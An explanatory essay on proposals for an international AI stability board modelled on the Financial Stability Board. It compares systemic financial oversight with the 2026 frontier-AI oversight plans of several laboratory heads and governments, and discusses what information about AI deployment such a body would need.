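# An AI stability board: assessing systemic AI risk on the model of financial stability authorities

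## Systemic risk and what the Financial Stability Board does

An AI stability board is a proposed international body that would look for risks arising from the way many firms use artificial intelligence (AI) at the same time. The model comes from finance, where supervisors mostly examined banks one at a time before the crisis of 2007–2009. Afterwards, governments set up bodies to watch the financial system as a whole, with the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in Basel doing so internationally. Several authors have since proposed a counterpart for AI, though none exists as of October 2026. The board would collect information from AI developers and the firms that depend on them, sort the risks, measure how many firms rely on the same systems, and test firms against a common set of severe scenarios.

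The Financial Stability Board (FSB) does less than its name suggests, and the comparison with finance is useful only if it takes this into account. The FSB has about 40 staff and cannot give orders to any bank. It also does not run stress tests, in which an authority works out how a bank would fare in a severe but plausible downturn.

### How sound banks can make an unsound system

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part of a system will spread, impair the whole system, and cause serious harm outside it. In a financial system, this can happen even when every bank looks healthy.

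Suppose ten identical banks each hold 60 in loans, 30 in mortgage bonds and 10 in cash, and owe their depositors 92. The remaining 8 is capital, the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A supervisor examines one bank and asks what would happen if depositors withdrew 20. The bank would pay out its 10 in cash and sell 10 of its bonds, leaving 60 in loans and 20 in bonds against 72 in deposits. Its capital would still be 8, so it passes. The supervisor repeats the test at each of the other nine banks, and they pass too.

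Then depositors withdraw 20 from each of the ten banks in the same week. Every bank has to sell bonds, and the usual buyers are the other banks, which are selling too. If the price falls by 30 percent, each bank loses 9 on its 30 of bonds, counting both those it sold and those it kept. That is more than its capital of 8, so all ten banks are insolvent. The supervisor's arithmetic was correct in all ten examinations. But each time the supervisor assumed that the bond price would hold, which was reasonable for one bank selling alone and wrong for ten selling together.

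The price fall in this example is a second-round effect, meaning harm caused by how firms and people react to the first shock. Real banks are also vulnerable to the first shock, because their loans are harder to turn into cash than their deposits are to withdraw (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to Financial Services*, 2019). In 2007–2009, panic spread until market participants would not make even routine transactions, and credit and economic activity then contracted for a long time.

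The standard definition of systemic risk in finance comes from *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, a bank owned by central banks) and the FSB. It defines systemic risk as the risk that damage to all or part of the financial system will disrupt financial services in a way that could seriously harm the real economy. A fall in asset prices is not systemic if it only makes people poorer, but it becomes systemic if it weakens banks so much that they cut their lending.

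According to the same guidance, the cause is incentives. A bank has reason to balance risk and return on its own books, but little reason to consider how its risk-taking affects everyone else. Size alone is a poor guide to systemic risk, because a cluster of small institutions can matter as much as a very large one if they get into distress at the same time. The chapter *Systemic Risk and the Financial System* distinguishes a "domino" model of systemic risk, in which one bank's failure brings down the banks that had lent to it, from a "tsunami" model, in which many banks are hit at once even if they have no dealings with each other. The ten banks above owe each other nothing, so an authority that only traced who had lent to whom would have found no danger among them.

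### Microprudential and macroprudential oversight

Financial authorities call oversight of each firm's soundness "microprudential" and oversight of the system the firms form together "macroprudential". In this example, the supervisor of the ten banks did the microprudential job competently. A macroprudential authority would have added up the banks' bond holdings and asked who was going to buy them.

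The two jobs can conflict. Selling risky assets early is prudent for one bank in trouble, but ruinous if every bank does it. Kranke and Yarrow (2018), in *The Global Governance of Systemic Risk*, trace the macroprudential view to economists at the BIS in the early 2000s, who wanted to correct a fallacy of composition, the inference that a system must be safe because each of its parts is. On this view, the risk lies in the connections between firms, so even careful examination of individual firms will not reveal it.

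Macroprudential work is also harder to do well than microprudential work. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, compare the two to judge where regulators could safely use AI, but the comparison also applies when people do the work. A microprudential supervisor has plenty of data and fairly stable rules, and a single wrong decision does little damage. A macroprudential authority prepares for systemic crises, which a typical OECD country suffers in about one year out of 43. Each crisis also differs from the last in the details that matter for prevention.

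The data also tend not to reach everyone who needs them. Much of what a firm records never leaves the firm, and what it reports may stay with one authority, or even one department of a central bank. According to Danielsson and Uthemann, nobody in 2008 had an overview of the whole market for structured credit, the securities that banks assembled from mortgages and other loans. Regulators understood only afterwards that banks had kept the slices whose risks they modelled worst. Mandatory reporting of many derivatives trades has since helped, but the barriers between authorities remain.

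### Origins, members and legal standing of the FSB

The heads of government of the Group of Twenty (G20), a forum of large economies, created the FSB in April 2009 to replace the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 countries had set up ten years earlier. The G20 leaders' London declaration called for a successor with "a stronger institutional basis and enhanced capacity", words that the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) repeats, but the FSB is still a light institution.

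The FSB's members are public authorities and international bodies, and no bank or other private firm can join. The authorities come from 24 countries and jurisdictions (Hong Kong has its own seat) and from the European Union, so some FSB documents count 24 jurisdictions and others 25. Most send their finance ministry and central bank, and many add a securities or banking regulator. Russia is still listed as a member, but its authorities have agreed to stay away from meetings for now. The international members are the IMF, the World Bank, the BIS, the OECD and six bodies of standard setters, supervisors and central bankers. The FSB also consults about 70 non-member jurisdictions through six regional groups.

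The Plenary, the assembly of the FSB's members, makes all the FSB's decisions. According to the FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance*, it has 59 representatives of jurisdictions, six of the international financial institutions and eight of the standard-setting and similar bodies. Larger economies with busier financial markets get more seats, but this matters less than it would in a parliament because the Plenary decides by consensus and never votes. The representatives of jurisdictions are central bank governors, heads of regulatory agencies and deputy finance ministers, or their immediate deputies, who can act at home on what they have agreed.

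A secretariat in Basel supports them. The FSB (2026) reports an average headcount of 38 for the year to March 2026 and costs of 15.2 million Swiss francs, of which the BIS paid 14.9 million. The BIS also provides the offices, computers and accounting free of charge. Most of the staff come from member authorities.

The FSB is an association under Swiss law with no treaty behind it, and its charter creates no legal rights or obligations (Article 23). Members still commit to maintain financial stability, keep their financial sectors open and transparent, implement international standards, and undergo peer reviews. The FSB has no court in which to enforce these commitments, but a member that breaks them faces criticism and some embarrassment.

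### From a vulnerability to a peer review

The FSB works in a three-stage cycle of assessing vulnerabilities, developing policy and monitoring how members implement it. A separate standing committee handles each stage.

The FSB first gathers information from its members. Its Standing Committee on Assessment of Vulnerabilities, chaired by the governor of the Bank of Canada, relies heavily on analysis that central banks, securities regulators and international institutions have already done. According to the FSB's *Vulnerabilities Assessment*, a technical sub-committee discusses new and evolving risks, and the committee then debates how much each one matters. The committee concentrates on risks that could spread across borders, because national authorities cannot easily see those on their own.

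The FSB (2021) adopted a surveillance framework with a common terminology and taxonomy of vulnerabilities to keep such debates from turning into arguments over words. According to XBRL International's *Financial Stability Board launches surveillance framework* (2021), the framework also sorts global vulnerabilities into those that matter now, those that may matter within two to three years, and those further off. Vulnerabilities that members judge material get closer monitoring and, where needed, a policy discussion.

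Whether this amounts to monitoring the system is disputed. Kranke and Yarrow reviewed the FSB's reports, methodological documents and consultation papers, and argue that in practice it turned systemic risk into a property of single large institutions because they are easier to score than a web of connections. They found that the IMF similarly treated the risk as a property of national financial markets. The criticism fits the FSB's list of global systemically important banks, but it fits the FSB's more recent work less well. The FSB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) includes among its vulnerabilities borrowing by investment funds, short-term lending against government bonds, and funds that promise quick withdrawals while holding assets that are slow to sell. These activities are spread over many firms, and the FSB repeatedly lacks data on them. In 2025 it set up a task force under its own chair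 to address the data gaps outside banking, beginning with one test case on leveraged trading in government bonds.

At the policy stage, another committee develops a response and the Plenary adopts it, usually as recommendations or guidance. In July 2025, for example, the FSB published its final recommendations on leverage outside the banking sector. Its output on AI takes the same form. The FSB's *Promoting global financial stability through strong financial sector policies* announces 12 sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI.

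Members then have to turn the text into law or supervisory rules at home, and a third committee checks on them, partly through peer review. Officials from some member authorities examine others, either one country at a time or on one theme across all of them. The FSB reviewed Spain and the Netherlands in 2025 and scheduled China and Türkiye for 2026. If the reviewers find that a policy is failing in many places, their findings go back to the committees that assess vulnerabilities and write policy.

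The results are mixed. All the FSB's member jurisdictions have implemented the 2013 version of the risk-based capital rules in Basel III, the main international standard for banks. Assessors found 18 of them compliant or largely compliant and six materially non-compliant. Adoption is patchier on newer subjects. By August 2025, two years after the FSB published its framework for crypto-assets, 11 jurisdictions had finished their rules for crypto-asset activities and only five had finished them for global stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value. In the foreword to the same report, the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, acknowledges that implementation of the post-crisis reforms has slowed, and the FSB has begun a review to find out why.

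It is hard to tell how much the peer reviews contributed to this success. The members had negotiated the bank rules themselves after a crisis that had frightened all of them, and many would probably have adopted something similar without the reviews. The figures do show that a body without legal powers can get common rules into national law across most of the large economies, though the process takes many years and leaves gaps.

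### Who does what, and who runs the stress tests

Several other authorities have similar names or overlapping membership, and it is easy to credit the FSB with their powers.

| Body | Who sits on it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Board | Finance ministries, central banks and regulators of 24 jurisdictions and the EU; international bodies | Assess vulnerabilities across finance and recommend policy, without legal force |
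| Basel Committee on Banking Supervision | Central banks and bank supervisors | Write minimum standards for banks, which take effect only through national or EU rules |
| Financial Stability Oversight Council (United States) | The Treasury Secretary, as chair, and the heads of the federal financial regulators, among others | Designate a firm that is not a bank for supervision by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank |
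| European Systemic Risk Board (EU) | Central bank governors and supervisors | Issue warnings and recommendations; those who receive a recommendation must act on it or explain why not |
| Central banks and supervisors | Each has its own management and legal mandate | Depending on national law, license and inspect firms, set capital requirements, impose penalties |

Stress tests belong almost entirely in the last row. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve tests the large American banks, writing the scenario and estimating each bank's losses with its own models. The Bank of England tests the main British lenders. In the European Union, the European Banking Authority sets the method and coordinates the exercise, and the European Systemic Risk Board supplies the adverse scenario. The banks calculate their own results, which the European Central Bank and national supervisors then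 check. The IMF also stress-tests whole national financial systems when it reviews them.

The FSB does none of this. Its charter lists nine tasks and allows for others that members agree on, but running stress tests is not among them. The closest thing it does is the Early Warning Exercise, which it conducts jointly with the IMF. Officials use the exercise to think through extreme but plausible ways the world economy could go wrong, and it does not pass or fail individual banks.

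The FSB is easily confused with the national authorities that run stress tests, because some of the same people hold senior posts in both. Bailey chairs the FSB and is also governor of the Bank of England. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, chairs the FSB committee that develops policy. The Bank of England and the Federal Reserve run stress tests under national law, with access to banks' books and the authority to make a bank respond to a bad result. An AI body that copied only the FSB would lack equivalent access and authority.

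### The functions an AI counterpart would have to fill

The FSB could not take on AI as a whole under its current mandate, which covers finance. In a letter published in August 2026, Bailey warned G20 finance ministers and central bank governors about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day (FSB, 2026). He called cyber risk the most immediate concern and asked governments to support the safe release of such models. The FSB is considering only what it can do "within its mandate and expertise". That mandate would not cover a hospital or an electricity network that depends on the same model as a bank.

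A counterpart for AI would have to fill five functions, which in finance belong to several different institutions.

- **Information.** Somebody has to know which firms use which models, and for what. The FSB can draw on national authorities that have collected reports from banks for decades, and even so it lacks data on much of the system outside banking.
- **Classification.** Members need an agreed vocabulary and an agreed way of sorting risks, or each will report something different under the same name.
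- **Measurement.** The IMF, BIS and FSB proposed three criteria for judging what is systemically important: size, the availability of substitutes, and connections to the rest of the system. They warned that the result would depend heavily on judgment and would shift with economic conditions, and that very specific criteria would invite firms to game them. The same questions apply to an AI model on which thousands of firms rely, beginning with how quickly those firms could switch to another.
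- **Scenarios.** Writing a severe sequence of events takes expertise. Running it takes cooperation from the firms or legal power over them, and in finance national and EU authorities supply the power.
- **Action.** Somebody has to be able to require a change when an assessment turns out badly.

The FSB can leave action to its members because a central bank or supervisor can order a bank to raise capital or stop a line of business. Few governments have an equivalent for AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, where no frontier developer is based. Only 22 percent of the provisions it identifies were in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required model developers to have their models evaluated. Almost none of the public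 bodies that evaluate AI in these jurisdictions have the power to act on their findings. An AI stability board with members like these could copy the FSB's committees and peer reviews, but most of the authorities receiving its recommendations could not enforce them.

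## Proposals for an AI counterpart: mandate, members and powers

The idea of copying the FSB for digital technology dates from 2019, before general-purpose models were in wide use, and its first advocates had online platforms in mind. By the autumn of 2026 there were several plans for overseeing AI itself, most of them from the heads of AI companies. Most of these plans would create a body closer to a licensing office than to a stability board.

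### The Digital Stability Board

Robert Fay, a former Bank of Canada official at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a Digital Stability Board in a 2019 essay. He and Rohinton Medhora, the think tank's president, developed the idea in a policy brief for the G20, *A Global Governance Framework for Digital Technologies* (2021). They compare the large platforms with the global banks of the 1990s and 2000s, which grew under light regulation because officials trusted self-interest and reputation to restrain them. They call the FSB's predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, a "talk shop" whose advice no country had to follow. They ask the G20 to do for platforms, big data and AI what it did for finance when it replaced the Forum with the FSB.

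Fay and Medhora's proposed board would have five tasks. It would coordinate standards and rules for data, algorithms and online content, and monitor whether countries and firms apply them. It would assess vulnerabilities in the digital economy that require a response from several countries. It would test new kinds of regulation in supervised trials, and pass its findings to other international organisations. They would begin with standards, because many organisations already write them without coordinating, and standards tend to be incorporated into law later.

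Assessing vulnerabilities is the task closest to the FSB's core work, and it faces the biggest obstacle. Fay and Medhora concede that the board would need the platforms' data and algorithms and that the platforms would resist. They point out that financial and drug regulators already obtain comparable access, but those regulators do so under national law. The FSB depends on members who have such rights, and a Digital Stability Board would likewise have only as much access as its members' laws allowed. Fay and Medhora also don't identify who would fund the board. Digital regulators have no counterpart to the BIS, which funds the FSB.

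Firms would have a larger role than in the FSB. Platforms would join governments, regulators, standard setters and civil society in discussions at the annual plenary and in the working groups that report to it. Platforms would also undergo peer review, whereas the FSB reviews governments. Fay and Medhora leave open who would decide when these parties disagree.

### Technoprudentialism and the Geotechnology Stability Board

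In August 2023 Ian Bremmer, founder of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection AI, extended the comparison with finance from platforms to AI in an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. Eurasia Group published short notes on the details. Its *Technoprudentialism* (2023) defines the title word as an approach that aims to find and reduce systemic risks to global stability from new technologies before they occur, without stifling innovation. The term was coined after "macroprudential", and the paper names the FSB, the BIS and the IMF as the bodies to imitate.

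The plan has three parts, which Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) sets out on a single page:

- **A scientific panel** under the United Nations, on the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, would report regularly on the state of AI and its risks, forecast scenarios and consider technical policy options.
- **A Geotechnology Stability Board** would pool the expertise of national regulators and standard setters, assess systemic vulnerabilities, and coordinate the response when AI causes a disruption.
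- **An arms-control regime** between the United States, China and their largest technology companies would monitor the spread of the most dangerous systems, for instance by tracking advanced chips and data centres.

The Board would be a technocratic body that works closely with large technology companies, which Eurasia Group treats as the counterparts of systemically important banks. The page doesn't mention any power to compel anyone or any source of funding. The Board's purpose also differs from the FSB's more than its name implies. Eurasia Group justifies the Board on the grounds that AI will almost certainly spread to rogue states and armed groups, which could use it as a weapon. That danger is real, but it is different from the risk of many firms relying on one system. A failure that stopped a thousand companies at once might count as one of the "systemic vulnerabilities" in the Board's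 brief, but the page doesn't explain how the Board would notice that they all depended on the same model.

Eurasia Group also overstates how separate financial governance is from politics when it describes macroprudential governance as working "largely above normal politics and geopolitics". Russia's authorities have agreed to stay away from FSB meetings, even though the members broadly share the goal of preventing bank collapses. In AI, the two leading powers are competing for the technology itself.

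The scientific panel is the only one of the three parts that now has a counterpart, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. A panel is the easiest alternative to a stability board to set up, because it needs no legal powers and governments can accept its findings without accepting any duty. It suits questions on which evidence is public, such as what models can do in published tests. It is less suited to assessing shared dependence, because which hospitals and banks run on which model is commercial information that firms mostly keep to themselves, and a panel that reviews published research has no way to obtain it.

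### The rival models of 2026

In June and July 2026 the heads of three leading American laboratories each proposed a plan for oversight, with the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model as the immediate reason. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before public release, and wanted the United States to set the terms. They disagreed about who should examine the models and what should happen after a bad result.

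In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models with aircraft and wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. A qualified third party would test each model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release.

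The company's accompanying framework (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each developer would test its own models and publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator with access to the unredacted report and the most capable models would then publish its own review. If the developer skipped a step or the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe, the agency could fine the developer, forbid further releases until it corrected the problem, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use.

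Much of the framework deals with how this could go wrong. Developers might shop around for the most lenient evaluator, so the agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. The government or a pooled industry fund could pay them, so that none depended on the company it examined. To restrain the agency, Congress could let it act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the risk, or require it to go to court for each remedy. The framework is the firmest of the American plans. Under the federal framework OpenAI had published eight days earlier, the evaluator cannot block anything, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out.

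The investor David Sacks called Amodei's idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences. He predicted long queues of models waiting for approval and a handicap against China, which would not accept the same constraints, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). The objection about China applies to any binding rule that only one country adopts. His prediction of queues applies more to the comparison with aircraft than to Anthropic's written framework, under which an evaluator reviews the developer periodically and the agency steps in after a violation. A developer in good standing would not obviously have to wait for approval before each release.

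In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes an AI standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) rather than the FSB. American brokers regulate themselves through FINRA, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The AI body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and industry would provide most of its funding. The body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored above the thresholds would count as frontier. Developers would submit frontier models for review up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. The body would renew its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret ones, so that developers could not train their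 models to pass. If matters became serious enough, it could coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories.

An industry-funded body can pay for scarce experts and large amounts of computing, and it can change a test without waiting for a legislature. The drawback is a conflict of interest like the one exposed in 2008, when rating agencies paid by the issuers of securities were found to have given good ratings to bad ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* makes that comparison and suggests splitting the money, so that neutral funds pay for deciding what "safe" means and the laboratories pay for shared testing equipment. It also warns that a body that tests every frontier model before release will, unlike FINRA, learn national secrets that foreign spies will try to steal. The same would apply to an international board that held a map of which power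 grids and banks relied on which AI systems.

Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory body and oversee it, which is why a draft plan put AI testing under a securities regulator. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays, without having confirmed it, a report in The Information that the three companies intend to launch such an authority by early 2027 with no government oversight. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. In *AI policy window*, OpenAI commits to building voluntary standards with other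 laboratories "with or without government support", which is consistent with the report.

The case for going ahead is that some common standard is better than none while Washington debates. But the new authority would have no equivalent of the SEC to back it. Brokers obey FINRA because federal law gives it power over them, and nobody has said what the new authority could do to a laboratory that ignored it.

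Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that Altman proposed an international forum at the G7 summit in June, an idea he then set out in the *Financial Times*. The forum would be led by the United States and include government representatives, technical experts and others. It would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) lists his precedents as aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency. It calls enforcement the open question, because outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data centre. The promise of access gives countries without a frontier developer a real reason to comply, but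 it does little to restrain the laboratories that supply the access. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* recommends adding enforcement.

By Stan's count, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI on 22 September 2026. Finland and Norway led the proposal, which includes common safety protocols, compulsory risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency. The agency would set standards and coordinate a collective response when a system crossed a dangerous capability threshold. This is the only plan of the year that started with states rather than with the companies or Washington. Its weakness is that most frontier developers are in two countries. Without those countries' participation, the agency could assess a model but not stop anyone from building it.

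### Vetting a model and assessing the system

| Proposal | Who would run it or sit on it | What it would examine | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Stability Board | Governments, regulators and standard setters, with platforms and civil society taking part | Vulnerabilities across the digital economy | Peer review of countries and platforms |
| Geotechnology Stability Board | Technical officials, working with large technology firms | AI threats to geopolitical stability | Coordinating a response |
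| Amodei's agency | A US agency, with independent evaluators | Each covered developer's models, for four risks | Blocking or reversing a release |
| Hassabis's standards body | Independent experts and open-source representatives | Each frontier model before release | Keeping a model off the US market |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as founders | Model tests, incidents and auditors | Not yet announced |
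| Altman's forum | Governments and experts, led by the United States | Capabilities and risks of advanced models | Granting access to those who follow the rules |
| Finnish-Norwegian agency | States | Risks of each model before release | Compulsory assessment, collective response |

Only the first two boards in the table focus mainly on anything broader than a model or its developer. The 2026 plans are for vetting, which resembles the examination of a single bank.

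Suppose a model passes every test in Amodei's four areas and goes on sale. In one region, thirty hospitals use it to schedule operations, the ambulance service uses it to assign vehicles, and the pharmacies' wholesaler uses it to reorder stock. A faulty update then makes the model unreliable for two days. Each organisation has a fallback, but each fallback relies partly on telephoning the others. The test results were correct, but they would have been the same however many customers the model had. Someone assessing the whole system would have asked for the customer list first.

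Anthropic's framework comes closest to addressing this, with a proposed report on the combined level of each risk across all the models a developer serves. But the report would combine the models of only one company, without adding up the customers, and would miss a cloud provider on which several developers depended.

Vetting still reduces systemic risk. If thousands of firms will rely on a model, catching a flaw before release protects all of them. The incident reports that Anthropic and the three laboratories envisage would also be useful to any later assessor. So the two tasks complement each other. A stability board would need to know, for example, if an evaluator found that a model was easy to hijack.

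But an authority that can only vet models may add to the risk when it acts. In June 2026, SiliconANGLE reports, a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic to pull its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models temporarily. Every customer who had built on them lost access at the same time. An agency with Amodei's power to reverse a release could, for good reasons, do the same to a much more widely used model. It would not know in advance whether it was inconveniencing some programmers or halting work at the hospitals in the example. Bank regulators faced this problem with large banks, which they could not safely close without knowing who depended on them. Hassabis's coordinated slowdown raises a similar question, because a body that had measured only individual models would be making a decision about the whole industry.

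### The main design choices

The FSB admits only public authorities, while most of the AI plans let firms in. The practical argument for including firms is that the laboratories have the data and most of the people who can interpret it. Bremmer and Suleyman go further, according to GZERO Media's summary of their essay. They argue that AI companies are already geopolitical actors with a kind of sovereignty over the technology, so rules made without them will not work. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the present arrangement, in which evaluators see a model when the company chooses, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time. An independent evaluator can therefore examine only what it is shown. A sensible division would let firms supply evidence and technical advice while public authorities decide what the evidence means. FINRA's public governors outnumber its industry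 ones, but critics still worry that their outlook drifts towards the industry's.

The number of countries that should belong depends on the body's task. The United States and China could vet nearly every frontier model between them, since their developers build most of them. Bremmer and Suleyman nevertheless want AI rules to be "impermeable" (comprehensive), because one bad actor or one runaway algorithm could threaten everyone. OpenAI has taken both sides within weeks. In May it backed a US-led watchdog that would include China, according to The Express Tribune (2026), but the coalition under discussion at the G7 in June, which PYMNTS compared to a NATO for AI, left China out. The case for broad membership is stronger for a stability board than for a licensing body, because the firms that depend on a model are spread over the whole world and only their own governments can ask them about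 it. A board limited to a few AI powers would know the models well but know very little about this dependence.

A broad membership makes decisions harder. The FSB's plenary works by consensus, which gives each member a veto. On an AI board, the same rule would let the United States or China suppress an unwelcome finding about its own companies. A former OECD official, writing in IPS Journal in October 2026, points to the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, whose members approve country assessments by consensus minus one, so the country under examination can object but cannot block the report alone. A board could use that rule for its assessments and keep full consensus for policy. Majority voting would go further, but the countries with the most to lose from it would probably not join.

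The same author raises a more awkward problem. The Basel Committee works because its members do roughly the same job in their own countries, and AI has no such group of officials. Few countries have an AI ministry, and the existing ones cannot investigate or punish anyone. One government might send its telecoms regulator, another a science adviser and a third its cyber agency, and none of them could promise that their country would carry out a recommendation.

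An advisory board is more realistic than one with binding international powers, which look out of reach for now. Schwab and colleagues summarise an analysis from Chatham House, a British think tank, which concludes that coordination will stay blocked while private firms hold the data on what models can do and international bodies lack enforcement power. According to that analysis, governments will act only after a cross-border AI crisis, and then through existing institutions. The *IPS Journal* article is more hopeful, citing how fast governments set up the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s. That example supports Chatham House's view at least as well, because the agency was created only after a crisis, as the FSB was after the 2008 crash. An advisory board would cost little and could gain experience before a crisis, but its members' weaknesses would carry over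 to it.

### Whether existing law is enough

An alternative is to create no new body and rely on existing regulators. The regulators of banks, hospitals, airlines and power companies already have legal force, and they can ask about AI as they ask about any other supplier. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, tells financial firms in its 2026 guidance to have outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. The writer Anton Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks governments without a frontier developer should concentrate on how firms deploy models, since they cannot control how others build them. Even the American government delayed or restricted several releases in the summer of 2026 without a new agency.

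Hassabis told Bloomberg that case-by-case talks with officials were not "very sustainable in the longer term", in an interview the Los Angeles Times ran as *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*. Fay and Medhora object that existing institutions are already fully occupied and that relying on them would leave governance piecemeal. Bremmer and Suleyman argue that models change faster than regulators can learn about them.

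Sector regulators can probably handle most problems within one sector, and they have powers that a new body would take years to acquire. But they are badly placed to notice a model that is moderately important in each of ten sectors, because none of them would list it as critical. Each would examine its own firms correctly and assume that the model's supplier would keep operating. A new body could fill this gap by adding up the model's importance across sectors, without a licence office or a power to ban models. The case for relying on existing law is a much stronger argument against Amodei's agency than against a small board that collects what sector regulators already know.

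Those regulators are currently required to find out very little. Schwab and colleagues searched the rules of their twenty jurisdictions for provisions that direct somebody to assess the systemic risk of general-purpose AI. Sixteen jurisdictions had at least one, counting Chile and Nigeria, which have only bills. Only four, the EU, Korea, Brazil and Australia, have such a provision in binding law. Brazil's binding rules cover the courts' own use of AI and the distribution of synthetic election material, and Australia's provision covers suppliers of internet services. Of the twenty, only the EU and Korea have a law in force that requires AI developers across the economy to assess these risks. The sample does not include the United States or China.

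The survey also uses a broad definition, counting any duty to assess risk at the level of a system, a sector or society. This includes a developer's duty to check whether its own model could help someone build a biological weapon. EU law likewise uses the term "systemic risk" for the dangerous capabilities of a single powerful model. The survey's category can also include a market's reliance on a few suppliers, but only two provisions call for monitoring the market rather than the models. Both come from the UK's competition authority, which undertook in 2024 to monitor partnerships between the companies that build and sell these models.

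Forty-six percent of the provisions place the duty of assessment on a public authority, but none of these requires the authority to examine a model before release. When developers or other firms make the assessment, it usually stays with them. Fewer than a quarter of all the provisions require anyone to send the result to a named authority, and 65 percent expressly do not. Only three provisions in the twenty jurisdictions place a duty on deployers, the firms that know which models they have built into their work.

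## Collecting information from firms and across borders

An AI stability board would have to assess the system using information about individual deployments. For example, a hypothetical bank uses one version of a model to investigate disputed payments, and buys it through a cloud company, not from the developer. The model can read customer records and freeze accounts but cannot move money. If the model stops working, forty employees can handle about a third of the cases by hand. In March, a faulty update made the model freeze 200 accounts by mistake.

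Each of these details affects the assessment. The model can freeze accounts, so a wrong answer locks a customer out, whereas an error by a model that only drafted letters would do less harm. The bank buys the model through a cloud company, so an outage at either supplier stops the work. The forty employees are a fallback only if the bank doesn't need them at the same time for other work that runs on the same model.

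The board would need comparable records from thousands of firms, and no single party holds all of them. The last column of the table lists the nearest existing sources, mostly from finance, where supervisors have the most practice.

| What the board needs to know | Who knows it | Nearest existing source |
|---|---|---|
| Which firms use which models | Deployers; developers and cloud companies for their direct customers | Surveys, many of them voluntary |
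| For which functions | Deployers | Inventories of AI uses at some financial firms |
| With what tools and permissions | Deployers | Talks between supervisors and firms |
| Through which suppliers | Deployers for direct suppliers, the suppliers themselves for the rest | Financial firms' registers of outside services |
| With what fallback | Deployers | Banks' recovery plans and maps of critical operations |
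| What has gone wrong | The developer, the deployer or the victim, and often only one of them | Incident reports, where a duty exists |

### What financial supervisors measure

The fullest attempt to collect such information for one sector is the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), which South Africa requested during its G20 presidency. The FSB surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. A large majority already collected data on AI adoption, mostly by sending questionnaires to firms, but far fewer could tell whether that adoption was making the financial system more fragile.

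The FSB divides its suggested indicators into direct and proxy ones. A direct indicator of adoption measures AI use itself. For example, a supervisor might keep an inventory of AI uses, sorted by activity, type of AI and how much the firm depends on each use, or track the share of firms of each size that use AI. A proxy indicator measures something that tends to accompany use, such as patent applications, job advertisements, technology spending, or how often executives mention AI to investors.

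Proxies are easy to collect because firms have already published the data, but they can mislead. The largest American banks have filed more than 1,400 AI-related patent applications over ten years, and AI's share of their applications has levelled off in the last three, but a US Census Bureau survey showed lenders' use of AI rising sharply in 2025. The two measures probably differ in part because banks that rent models have nothing to patent. The Census survey is one of the quickest sources, with new results every two weeks. But it records only whether a firm uses AI now and whether it expects to within six months, and it covers the largest financial institutions unevenly.

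The Financial Stability Board assesses suppliers using tests adapted from those it developed for outside services in general. A service is critical to a firm if its failure could seriously impair the firm's viability, critical operations or ability to meet important legal obligations. A supervisor could look for such services in the firm's register of suppliers or its plan for surviving a crisis. The supplier cannot determine whether its service is critical to the firm, because one bank may use a model to write marketing emails while another uses the same model to screen payments.

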